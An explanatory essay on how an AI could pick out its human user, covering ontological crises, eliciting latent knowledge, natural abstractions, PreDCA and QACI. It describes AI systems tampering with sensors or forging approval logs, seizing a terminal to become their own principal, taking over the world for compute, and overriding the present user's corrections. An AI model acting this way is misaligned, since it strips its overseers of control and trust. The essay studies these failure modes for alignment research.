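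A limit on complexity also favours the intended concept when that concept is a strawberry, because a strawberry is simpler than User2's opinion of it. But Alice's wishes are far more complicated than a line in a log, so the same limit would favour the log. Her engineer instead needs to limit how far downstream the concept may lie, which requires finding the boundary between Alice and the keyboard in the assistant's world model.

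## Finding the human in the AI's own model of the world

An AI's *ontology* is the set of things and properties its world model uses to describe the world. Alice's engineer thinks in terms of people, keyboards and logs, but the assistant may divide the world differently, and the parts of its model aren't labeled. *Ontology identification* means finding the part of an AI's model that corresponds to something people have in mind. Researchers usually introduce it with an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible. They chose diamond because it is far easier to define than a person. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

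### Looking for carbon

Suppose the AI has unlimited computing power and considers every computer program that could predict the images from its webcam. The programmers know what each program's output means, because it has to match the images, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. The best predictor might contain a list of atoms, or it might simulate a civilisation whose scientists work out what the webcam will show next. No general rule would find the carbon in both, and a definition that looks for the user among all possible computations has the same problem. Asking for images of diamonds instead wouldn't help, since the AI could use a photograph, as the paperclip machine could.

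They might therefore allow only programs that simulate a universe of atoms in a format they have chosen. Each atom has a type (carbon is type 6) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A utility function can then count the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

This would work if atoms had no parts. Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, which none of the permitted programs can describe directly. To explain the results of nuclear experiments, the AI would have to suppose that something like a giant computer, built of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls the webcam. The AI would then ignore the carbon around it and try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer.

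If the programmers let the AI adopt nuclear physics, its model no longer contains the type-6 objects its utility function refers to. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent has a better model, but its goal may no longer be well defined. A chemist would say that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons and keep using the word. An AI needs a rule for redefining its terms in this way, and the rule has to settle new questions. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a definition that never mentioned neutrons doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

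### When the AI can't find its programmers

An AI that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but the instruction to ask them also refers to something in its model. Suppose the model in Alice's assistant starts with one object per person, each with a name and a messaging address, and the assistant is instructed to ask object 12, Alice. After an upgrade, the model describes cells, devices, accounts and habits, with no single object for a person. The assistant now has to reinterpret "ask Alice" before it can ask her anything. The closest match to object 12 could well be her user account, which also has a name and a messaging address.

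This can happen when the AI finds a more efficient way of describing what it already knows, even if nobody discovers new physics. It would be safer for the AI to consult Alice before discarding the old model, while it can still identify her as object 12. But she would have to answer some hard questions that never arose in a model with one object per person, such as whether the notes on her phone are part of her.

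### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc proposed a method for translating the goal from the old model to the new one. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old model. The method constructs a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with a probability for each. The value of a new state s is then U(φ(s)), or the probability-weighted average of U when φ maps s to several states.

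To choose φ, the method looks for a pair of maps, φ and one in the other direction, that let each model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give roughly the right answer. The models should also agree about what the agent will sense. De Blanc measured each mismatch by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which expresses how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimised the total.

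De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares and then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new centre square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and warned that it would need too much computation for large models.

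Suppose the old model has two states, one where Alice approves of a draft, worth 1, and one where she doesn't, worth 0. The new model has four states because it represents her brain and the log separately. Two translations between the models seem natural.

| Alice's brain | The log | Value if φ follows the brain | Value if φ follows the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the letter sent | "approved" | 1 | 1 |
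| Doesn't want it sent | "rejected" | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't want it sent | "approved" (forged) | 0 | 1 |
| Wants the letter sent | "rejected" (faulty) | 1 | 0 |

The translations agree in both ordinary states and disagree when the log is wrong. De Blanc's criterion selects one of them, but it can select the wrong one. Suppose the assistant senses only the log, and its old model put the chance that the log misreported Alice at 1 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that each day's state is independent of the previous day and the assistant's actions, and that forged approvals are as common as faulty rejections. Then the criterion can distinguish the two translations only by their predictions about the log.

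In the forged state, the new model predicts with certainty that the assistant will see "approved". If φ follows the brain, the old model gives this a probability of 1 per cent, a mismatch of log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. The faulty rejection adds the same amount, for a total of about 13.3 bits over the four states. If φ follows the log, the total is about 0.06 bits. The method therefore selects the log, and a forged approval receives full value. This happens even though forgeries are rare, because the criterion weights every state equally.

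Adding sensors can reverse this. If a microphone also picks up Alice's spoken answer, and the old model gave it as much weight as the log, the two translations tie. If a camera also records her nodding or shaking her head, the translation that follows her brain wins.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests specifying what the designers care about and matching that specification to objects in the model the agent learns. The aim was to stop an agent from deluding itself by altering its own observations. Matching the specification this way avoids translating from an old model, but the specification still has to fit Alice better than it fits her account or a thief at her desk.

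### The pointers problem

So far the AI has been translating its own earlier concepts, but the concepts that matter here belong to people. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth described the resulting difficulty, which is that people mostly care about *latent variables*, things they infer instead of sensing directly. Alice sees her landlord's letters but cares about his opinion of her, which she has to infer. She wants him to think well of her, even if she never finds out whether he does.

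Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that used this person's model of the world would make bad predictions because the model includes ghosts, but a more accurate model would contain no ghosts for the AI to make happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. If an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds, they will rank a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. They won't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out, so the AI may learn that people want massacres kept out of the news.

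The concept of a tree is more likely than the concept of a ghost to appear in an AI's model of the world. Examining one tree reveals something about others, so even an AI with a very different model from ours would have a use for the concept. Alice seems more like a tree in this respect. But if her engineer believes she has an indivisible self that must either survive an upload or not, that part of the engineer's concept of her may, like the concept of a ghost, match nothing in the world.

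### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even when a concept has a counterpart in the AI's model, training may teach the wrong translation between the two. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans look good only because someone has tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, so Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter* to answer questions about what the predictor knows.

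*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* searches those points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

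People can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases both reporters give the same answers. Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, as User2's slips favoured the button. The reporters give different answers when tampering is good enough to fool people. For example, Alice rejected draft 13, but the log records it as approved. If her engineer asked whether she approved it, a direct translator would answer no, while a human simulator that reasoned from the log would answer yes.

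Christiano and colleagues considered having one person tamper with the vault and then label the results, so that the labels included facts other people would miss. A reporter could still match these labels by imitating an unusually thorough person who checked for every trick the tamperer might have thought of, but it would fail on tricks no human could think of. The researchers also admitted that they couldn't say precisely what a correct translation is, or why one should exist.

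Another idea is to train against answers that change suddenly between similar situations. A perfect forgery of Alice's approval resembles clumsier forgeries that her engineer would notice. A direct translator labels them all as forgeries, whereas a human simulator's answer changes suddenly once the forgery is good enough. To discourage such jumps, the engineer would need to know which states of the assistant's model are close to one another, which is hard to know without already understanding the model.

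### Correcting feedback for what people believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead interprets human feedback using what the evaluators believe. It cites a case in which judges praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. An engineer who knew what the judges believed could credit the praise to grasping, which is what they meant to reward.

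In Lang and Forré's theory, a person attaches a value Rᵢ to each feature i of an outcome. The outcome has feature i to degree λᵢ, but the person believes the degree is εᵢ. The outcome's value is therefore the sum of λᵢRᵢ, while the person's feedback is the sum of εᵢRᵢ. Lang and Forré proved that an engineer who knows what the person believed can work out every outcome's value from the feedback, provided that each outcome's list of true degrees is a weighted sum of the lists of believed degrees for the outcomes the person has judged.

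One of their examples describes computer code by four features: a security flaw, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator judges four programs and believes their features are (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The last program does have a security flaw, but the evaluator misses it. Since the first number is always 0, an AI can't learn R₁, the reward for a security flaw, from the feedback, and it could conclude that security flaws are good. Adding a program whose flaw the evaluator notices, with features (1, 0, 0, 1), fixes this. Subtracting the feedback for (0, 0, 0, 1) from the feedback for the new program gives exactly R₁, even though the evaluator still misses the flaw in the other program.

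This is encouraging for Alice. She doesn't have to detect every forged approval, as long as she recognises some and her engineer knows which. But nobody has an exact list of her beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the list if a linear translation converts its features and beliefs into hers. They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model, adjusted to imitate a person's beliefs, and call that adjustment the most speculative part. They also assume that the feedback came from the person, which is in doubt when someone forges a log.

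### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Identifying the human would be easier if the AI already had the right concept. According to the *natural abstraction* hypothesis, many kinds of minds will form similar concepts because the world's structure favours some ways of dividing it up. Children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they already had concepts for most of the things it might mean.

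Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent can be sure that its concept translates into another's. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain why the observations are related. One agent's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: to an agent that knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂;
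- redundancy: an agent could work out Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part give no further information about a distant part. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if Λ is natural, any variable the other agent uses determines Λ, as long as that variable satisfies mediation. Only natural variables have this guarantee, because the second agent might use X₁ itself as its explanation, so Λ must be computable from X₁, and likewise from X₂. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

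"This person" looks like a fairly good candidate. A recording of Alice on Monday and a photograph on Tuesday can each identify her, and they have much in common because they are of the same woman. Her approval of draft 13 looks less promising because it leaves few traces. If the assistant sees only the network message and the log, what they share is the typed text, which could have come from a thief. *A Test Suite for Concepts* says that work in this area has too few precisely worked examples, and a person would be a useful one to add.

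Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence from neural networks. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers compare more pairs of layers and report the best match. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, the overall similarity largely disappeared, but networks still tended to agree about which items were close neighbours.

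Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction could have removed the overall similarity, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on larger patterns of relations as well as on close neighbours, but much less on exact distances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models represent their inputs similarly but differ in how they turn those inputs into decisions. On one measure, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so shared design explains some of the resemblance.

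Agreement about neighbours would help an engineer find the region of a network that concerns Alice. It would be less useful for distinguishing Alice from her account, since the two would probably be close neighbours in every network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures don't by themselves establish what the structures are about, which is the same problem as in the frog example.

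### What language models represent about their users

Current language models make inferences about the person they are talking to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the set of these inferences the *user model*. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model must fill in the user's gender in a made-up Wikipedia entry.

Researchers often look for such inferences with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model, with accuracies of 94 to 98 per cent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes from the wording of the users' messages alone, without a language model, with accuracies of 91 to 98 per cent. The probes may have picked up only the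 wording, so their accuracy doesn't establish that the model had inferred these attributes.

Changing the representation is a better test than reading it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compressed what a model inferred from a conversation into a list of 128 numbers. They trained the compression so that a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation, when given the list, would answer questions about the user as the original did. Editing the list changed 78 per cent of one Llama model's answers about a chosen attribute, compared with 21 per cent for a similar edit to its uncompressed activity. The edits were imprecise, since they also changed 37 per cent of answers about other attributes.

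Holmov and colleagues also found that when they edited the model to make the user seem well-intentioned, its refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 per cent. They found related structure in three separately trained models. After they rotated one model's lists to fit another, the second model's estimate of the user changed to match the first's in 53 to 54 per cent of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis as it applies to models' representations of the user.

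These lists describe what a user seems to be like but don't identify the person. Two strangers with similar habits could have nearly the same list, while Alice could have different ones when calm and when furious. The role of user can also be separated from the individual. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activity that makes the model write more like a user, but pushing it along that direction could obscure the profile of the particular user it was meant to imitate.

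### Having the concept and acting on it

An engineer who found the assistant's variable for "Alice wants this letter sent" could try to make that variable its objective. The assistant would then choose plans by the variable's predicted value, so forging the log would gain nothing if the assistant's model represented the forgery correctly. The engineer would have to locate the variable again whenever the model changed, perhaps often. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found this kind of change in directions that represent concepts such as whether a statement is factual.

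Without such a link, a good concept of Alice does little to ensure that the AI serves her, since a con artist also has a detailed and accurate model of the victim. The refusals that Holmov and colleagues changed show that a model's behaviour can depend on what it infers about its user, but not that the model acts for the user's sake.

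## Defining the user mathematically: PreDCA and QACI

Two proposals define the user mathematically in a way that applies to any world model, so nobody has to find Alice again when the assistant's model changes. Vanessa Kosoy proposed *PreDCA* (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022, and Tamsin Leake proposed *QACI* (question-answer counterfactual interval) soon afterwards. The assistant looks for the program that Alice's brain runs under PreDCA, and for two computer files that mark a period when she was at work under QACI.

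### Describing the universe from outside

Most theories of ideal agents describe the world as the agent observes it. In the best known, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power forms hypotheses that predict its own observations. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that this is a problem because physics is fairly simple as a theory of particles and fields, but predicting a camera's pixels also requires extremely long rules for translating particles into pixels.

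An agent like AIXI could take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel from its camera is black, such as when someone covers it with a towel, because that condition is very short to state in terms of pixels. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since the laws of physics don't depend on whether a camera is covered. Such an agent also can't form hypotheses about anything that happened before it existed, including who built it.

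Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) develops a theory in which every hypothesis describes the universe from outside. The AI knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere in the universe a hypothesis describes, the AI can more or less ignore that hypothesis.

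Each hypothesis covers the state of the physical world and the outputs of all programs, including outputs the AI hasn't worked out. The AI is "infra-Bayesian", meaning that it can use a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by the distribution that is worst for it. For example, if it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, it values a bet on heads as if the chance were 40 per cent. PreDCA needs this feature because, with ordinary probabilities, its test for whether a program is running counts nearly every program as running.

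### Which programs are agents

According to that test, the universe runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. In 2018, a computer ran a program that checked whether 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 is prime and found that it is. If the output had been "not prime", nobody would have announced a new record for the largest known prime, so the universe ran that program. A program that nobody has ever run could have had any output without changing anything. The same test applies to brains. On Kosoy's view, Alice's brain runs a program that turns what she sees and hears into what she does.

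PreDCA then measures how well a program G serves a utility function U:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)]

Here ⌈G⌉ is the boundary that the program's inputs and outputs cross, G\* is the policy it follows, and π is a policy chosen at random. The probability is therefore the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as G does. The program's agency, relative to U, is:

g(G|U) − K(U)

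K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Suppose only one random policy in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, would do as well as G. Then g is 40 bits, and if U takes 25 bits to describe, the program's agency is 15 bits.

Subtracting K(U) prevents a table from counting as an agent. A table perfectly satisfies a utility function that rewards being exactly that table. If the table's exact state takes a million bits to describe, a random policy has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of reproducing it, so g is a million bits. But the utility function also takes about a million bits to describe, so g minus K(U) is about zero.

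PreDCA uses the same numbers to infer what an agent wants, giving each utility function a weight proportional to 2 to the power of g − K. Suppose Alice takes four things from a basket of 16, and they are the only red ones. A random choice would do this one time in 1,820, so g is about 10.8 bits. If "prefers red things" takes 5 bits to describe, 5.8 bits remain. "Prefers an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" has a higher g, about 15.4 bits, because only one ordered choice in 43,680 matches it. But specifying that order also takes about 15.4 bits, which cancels the gain. PreDCA therefore gives the preference for red about 57 times the weight.

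### Which agent is the user

An agent H is a *precursor* of the assistant G if H could have followed some policy under which G's source code would never have run. Alice is a precursor because she could have decided not to install the assistant. So are its engineers and a cleaner who could have unplugged the server for good. An agent that exists only because of something the assistant did is not a precursor, so the assistant can't create a more convenient principal for itself.

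This definition has a technical gap when a hypothesis already states that Alice installed the assistant. Supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis, so the theory can't be used to work out what would have happened. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Alice's decision open, as long as they aren't much longer to state. She still listed possible holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

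In the original proposal, the AI uses a rough classifier, based partly on neuroscience, to pick out the humans among its precursors. It discards hypotheses in which some precursors appear to be simulators, then serves a combination of the humans' utility functions. Kosoy later added a way to identify a single user by looking at who influences the AI, and whom the AI influences, soon after it starts.

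In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy imagines an AI that starts up in a room with its user, who can see everything it displays while a camera records her. The user is the agent who is in a short loop of influence with the AI. For example, if the AI displays a sentence when it starts, and Alice reads it and types a reply, influence travels from the AI to Alice and back within seconds. An engineer who reads the logs that evening and changes a setting completes a much slower loop. The AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one agent in a short loop with it.

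A bystander could be mistaken for the user. Suppose Alice's colleague Ben is watching over her shoulder. He is also a precursor, since he could have pulled out the plug. The theory can compare the two by *mutual information*, the amount that one agent's choices reveal about another's observations. The assistant receives three bits from Alice if she types one of eight equally likely words, but only one bit from Ben if he just nods or shakes his head with equal probability. A threshold of two bits would then select only Alice.

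But if Ben starts calling out words, both of them could pass the threshold. The AI would then discard the true hypothesis that it is in a room with Alice and Ben, and would have to act on false ones. Kosoy warns that designers must correctly set how much agency a program needs to count as an agent, and must make sure that the room contains no other agents. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which a teleportation machine merges a scientist with an insect that got in with him. Keeping other people out of the room would solve the problem for Alice, but not for a couple or a company that wanted to share an AI. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups for later.

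Switching on the AI fixes who the user is, much as a baptism fixes what a name refers to in the causal theory of names. The user is whoever is in the loop at that moment, so a thief who takes over the keyboard ten years later is not the user. Devitt and Sterelny thought a baptism also needs a general category, and the requirement that the user be an agent supplies one.

It is less clear where the agent's boundary falls. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether a person's outputs are muscle movements or signals at the surface of the brain, and whether an AI connected to muscle sensors would refer to the muscles or to the sensors. Kosoy answers that the boundary should be determined by the measure of agency, but she doesn't know where that would put it for a human. A program made up of Alice and her keyboard might score about as highly as Alice alone.

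### Why the user is a snapshot

PreDCA uses the same analysis of influence to find the point at which the AI first affects its user. It then defines the utility function by the program that was running before that point, which makes the user a snapshot user. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her trivial drafts until she no longer wants to check its work. Under PreDCA, this doesn't change the assistant's objective, which depends on what she was like before it started. Drugging her or forging a log entry wouldn't help it either, because there is no approval signal to maximise and the log is only one piece of evidence about her.

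A snapshot of the program Alice's brain was running contains more than a record of her past behaviour, so it can guide the assistant in situations she had never faced. She may never have received an eviction notice before she installed the assistant, but the program determines how she would have responded to one.

The AI still has to work out what the earlier Alice was like from surviving traces, such as photographs, purchases and old letters. Somebody could destroy these or plant false ones. Supporters of PreDCA reply that events leave many traces, and that an AI capable enough to be dangerous could usually reconstruct the events. Nobody has shown how much evidence would survive a determined attempt to destroy it. The AI itself has no reason to plant false evidence, since that would only make it worse at its own task.

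The more serious problem is that Alice loses control. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to her only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If the earlier Alice wanted to be able to change her mind, the AI has a reason to let her. But if it has misunderstood the earlier Alice, the present Alice may be unable to correct it. This conflicts with the rule that the assistant should follow her latest order, which Kosoy doesn't try to preserve. She considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise.

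### Whether the utility function only describes what Alice does

The subtraction that disqualified the table may not work for a person who has made many choices. Suppose, with unrealistically small numbers, that Alice's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and she has made 5,000 yes-or-no choices. For the utility function "behave exactly as this program does", only one random sequence of choices in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ matches hers, so g is 5,000 bits. Subtracting the roughly 1,000 bits needed to describe that function leaves an agency of about 4,000. Suppose "wants polite letters" takes 200 bits to describe and has a g of 3,000 bits, for an agency of 2,800. PreDCA would then assign Alice the goal of behaving exactly like Alice, which wouldn't help an assistant do anything better than she does.

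*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces g with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as Alice. If the goal is to behave exactly like her, that program is her own, so the score is 1,000 − 1,000, or zero. If the shortest program that writes letters as politely as she does takes 600 bits, the score for polite letters is 600 − 200, or 400 bits, so this explanation scores higher.

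A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* noticed that the new measure can underrate powerful agents. A program that tries every possible letter and sends the most polite one might need only 30 bits beyond the 200 that describe politeness. Because it would do at least as well as Alice, her score would fall to 30 bits. The program itself would score no more than 30 bits, despite writing superb letters. Kosoy agreed that the measure is only a toy model. A realistic version would also have to account for computing time, since trying every letter would take far too long.

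Behaviour may also fit several utility functions equally well. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from differences that don't matter. Another reader suggested changing the utility function somewhere far from anything the agent would do, and Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated. For example, an agent would behave identically under two utility functions that differ only in how they value the outcomes of an action it never takes, but an assistant with more options than Alice might make some of those outcomes possible. Other versions of the conjecture may still be true.

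A broader objection is that people don't have utility functions at all. Kosoy compares this to the objection that the sun has no exact centre of mass, because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers still use the sun's centre of mass successfully. The comparison is reasonable, but astronomers know how large their error is, and nobody has yet estimated the error for Alice's utility function.

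### QACI

Leake's proposal avoids having to identify agents or infer their goals. Suppose a computer saves a long random file, the *question*, on Alice's laptop on Monday. Alice works on it until Friday and saves a second file, the *answer*. Someone switches on the AI the following week. The real question can be meaningless because it only has to mark a place and a time. The AI has to work out what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request to score the AI's possible actions.

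Leake and Persson wrote out the full mathematics. The AI interprets the answer as a formula that gives each action a score between 0 and 1. The formula can include further questions, so Alice could pass her unfinished notes to herself in another imaginary week. The AI tries to choose one action with a high score and then stops. In a separate explanation, Leake expects that action to be building and launching a better AI.

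The AI first has to find the files in a universe described only by its physics. Leake and Persson consider pairs of programs, f and g (unrelated to Kosoy's g):

- f takes a state of the world and separates the contents of the file from everything else;
- g takes different contents, combines them with everything else and produces the altered world.

Applying f to the altered world must return the new contents and leave everything else unchanged. Each pair that passes this test receives a weight:

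weight = simplicity of (f, g) × average of (shared past ÷ running time)

The average covers all possible replacements for the file. *Shared past* measures how much history the altered world has in common with the real one. This may be one reason to generate the question randomly. If the question came from a quantum measurement, a different question might require only a different result, with nearly everything before the measurement unchanged.

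The result is a set of weighted guesses about where the question is. Suppose there are three:

| Possible location of the question | Weight | Is the order right? | What a different question would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's laptop on Monday | 40% | Yes | What Alice reads |
| A backup made on Tuesday | 25% | Yes | Only the backup |
| A copy the AI made after it started | 35% | No | Nothing Alice ever sees |

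QACI requires the question to come before the answer, and the answer before the AI. Otherwise, the AI could fill the universe with fake questions and answers that were easier to find than the real ones. In Leake and Persson's version, the AI has two large files of observations, and the question must lie between them in time. The search for the answer starts from the altered question and favours the closest match in time.

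Excluding the third location leaves the laptop with 62 per cent of the remaining weight and the backup with 38 per cent. The backup has the right order but is still wrong, because changing it would not change what Alice reads. As a further safeguard, the answer must carry a signature about two billion bits long, computed from the answer and the altered question together. Alice would have signed her answer using the question she actually read, so her real answer would not match an altered backup. However, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers for each question location to add up to one, so that a location isn't penalised because its answer is hard to find. As a result, even if only very poor matches exist for the backup, they could still receive its full 38 per cent.

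QACI uses a file to find Alice, much as an approval signal does, but the AI can't improve its score by altering the file, because its objective depends on an imaginary version of a week that has already ended. Leake doesn't need to decide whether Alice is a body, a brain or a program, because the week contains all three. It also contains everything else that affected the answer, so if Ben wrote half the answer, or Alice had a fever on Thursday, the scores would reflect that.

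Leake acknowledges that this AI cares only about finding a high-scoring action, not about Alice or the world she lives in. If it could escape from its computer, it would take over the world to get more computing power for the search. Leake therefore wants to isolate it so that it can affect the world only through the action it finally chooses.

### Whether anyone could compute this

No computer can carry out either definition exactly. No program can find K(U) for every U, since that requires knowing whether any shorter program would eventually produce U. QACI also refers to the whole history of the universe from its initial state.

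Leake replies that people often make reasonable guesses about questions they couldn't compute. Predicting from the start of the universe whether a certain boy is thinking about his father or the Pope's uncle would take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone who knows him would guess his father. A capable AI could guess at least as well, and could ask people for help. Kosoy likewise treats her definition as a specification of what the AI should optimise, and hopes researchers will find a practical algorithm that approximates it. She plans to start with simplified models that ignore limits on computing power, then gradually add those limits.

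These replies seem right about ordinary cases, but an AI's guesses would be hard to check. Anyone who knows the boy can check a guess about what he was thinking by asking him, but nobody can observe what Alice would have written in a week that never happened, or calculate her exact agency. If the AI guessed wrongly, its designers might not find out until it acted.

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* doubts that anyone can specify a particular human mathematically. It considers defining the principal as the agent with access to a certain terminal, and objects that the AI could seize the terminal and become its own principal. PreDCA and QACI both answer this objection by defining the user through events from before the AI could seize anything. The essay also argues that Kosoy's approach rests on assumptions very few people understand well enough to question, and this objection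 is harder to answer.

One commenter on *The hard core of alignment* suggested describing the person in ordinary language, because language models understand it and a sentence is far shorter than a formula. The reply was that further training by reward could change what the model's words mean. A formula keeps its meaning during training, but the AI still has to try to satisfy it.

### Later work

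Kosoy has renamed PreDCA twice, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to *Computational Superimitation*, or COSI. *Superimitation* means observing how someone behaves and pursuing their goals much more effectively than they do. She also renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism.

The original theory placed a strange restriction on values, which Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*. An agent could value a computation running, but it couldn't count this as bad. If suffering is a kind of computation, an AI built on the theory might have ignored Alice's wish for less suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops a version without the principle, and Kosoy now says the problem has a seemingly satisfactory solution.

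Kosoy's programme is still active. She leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and announced two further papers on the underlying learning theory in April and June 2025. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application to hire a third researcher, she describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The application lists superimitation as one candidate use of the theory, but the team mainly works on more basic questions about how agents learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* described the scheme itself as an informal model that did not yet have even a rigorous toy version.

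Kosoy has said she hopes to build a superintelligent AI on some version of COSI, but only once the theory is far more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions thoroughly, in theory and on smaller models. Even then, she would go ahead only if she could no longer wait for stronger evidence because other developers were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

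QACI's status is less clear. Leake's *Orthogonal* announced an organisation of that name to do this kind of research, and Leake and Persson produced their mathematics there. Their version left some choices open, including how to combine the scores from different guesses about where the question is. They suggested either a simple average or a bargaining rule that would make it harder to use threats to favour one set of scores over another.

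## Excluding copies and simulations of the user

A description that fits Alice can also fit a digital copy of her or a character in a simulation. Leake divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In a *naive mislocation*, the description happens to match something useless, such as a backup of the question file that Alice never reads. In an *adversarial mislocation*, an agent has built decoys that match the description. This agent could be the AI itself, if a fake Alice would make its job easier, or somebody far away who wants to control the AI. A more exact description often fixes a naive mislocation, but an adversary who learns the new description can build better decoys.

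### Counting copies

Suppose there are 999 copies of Alice that the assistant can't distinguish from the original. If its rule gives every instance equal weight, the original gets 0.1 per cent of the weight. If the rule counts only instances that existed before the AI, she gets all the weight if every copy was made after the AI, and 10 per cent if nine of the copies were made before it.

The rule could instead favour whichever instance takes the fewest bits to pick out. If the original takes ten bits fewer than any copy, she counts 1,024 times as much as each one. With 999 copies, her share of the total weight is 1,024/2,023, or 50.6 per cent, but with a million it falls to about 0.1 per cent. Whoever makes the copies can cancel each bit of her advantage by doubling the number of copies.

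Emily Adlam argues in *Questioning Self-Location* (2026) that rationality does not require equal weights. She imagines seven duplicates who wake up with hair of different colours and have not yet seen a mirror. No physical process assigned the original person to one of the seven, so there are no odds to discover. A duplicate who wants to maximise the group's winnings should bet as if she were equally likely to have each colour. A duplicate who learns that the red-haired one is about to die may prefer to bet for the benefit of the other six. Adlam concludes that the probabilities reflect how much someone cares about each duplicate.

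If Adlam is right, Alice's designer can reasonably choose to give copies no weight. The designer still has to write a rule that identifies them, and a rule about dates doesn't identify simulations, because a simulated world has its own history in which a simulated Alice exists before a simulated AI.

PreDCA is less vulnerable to exact copies of Alice than to altered copies or the agents who run simulations. In Kosoy's theory, the number of times a program runs isn't well defined, and exact copies all run the same program. They therefore have the same utility function, so an AI that found a copy would serve the same wishes.

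### The simulation argument

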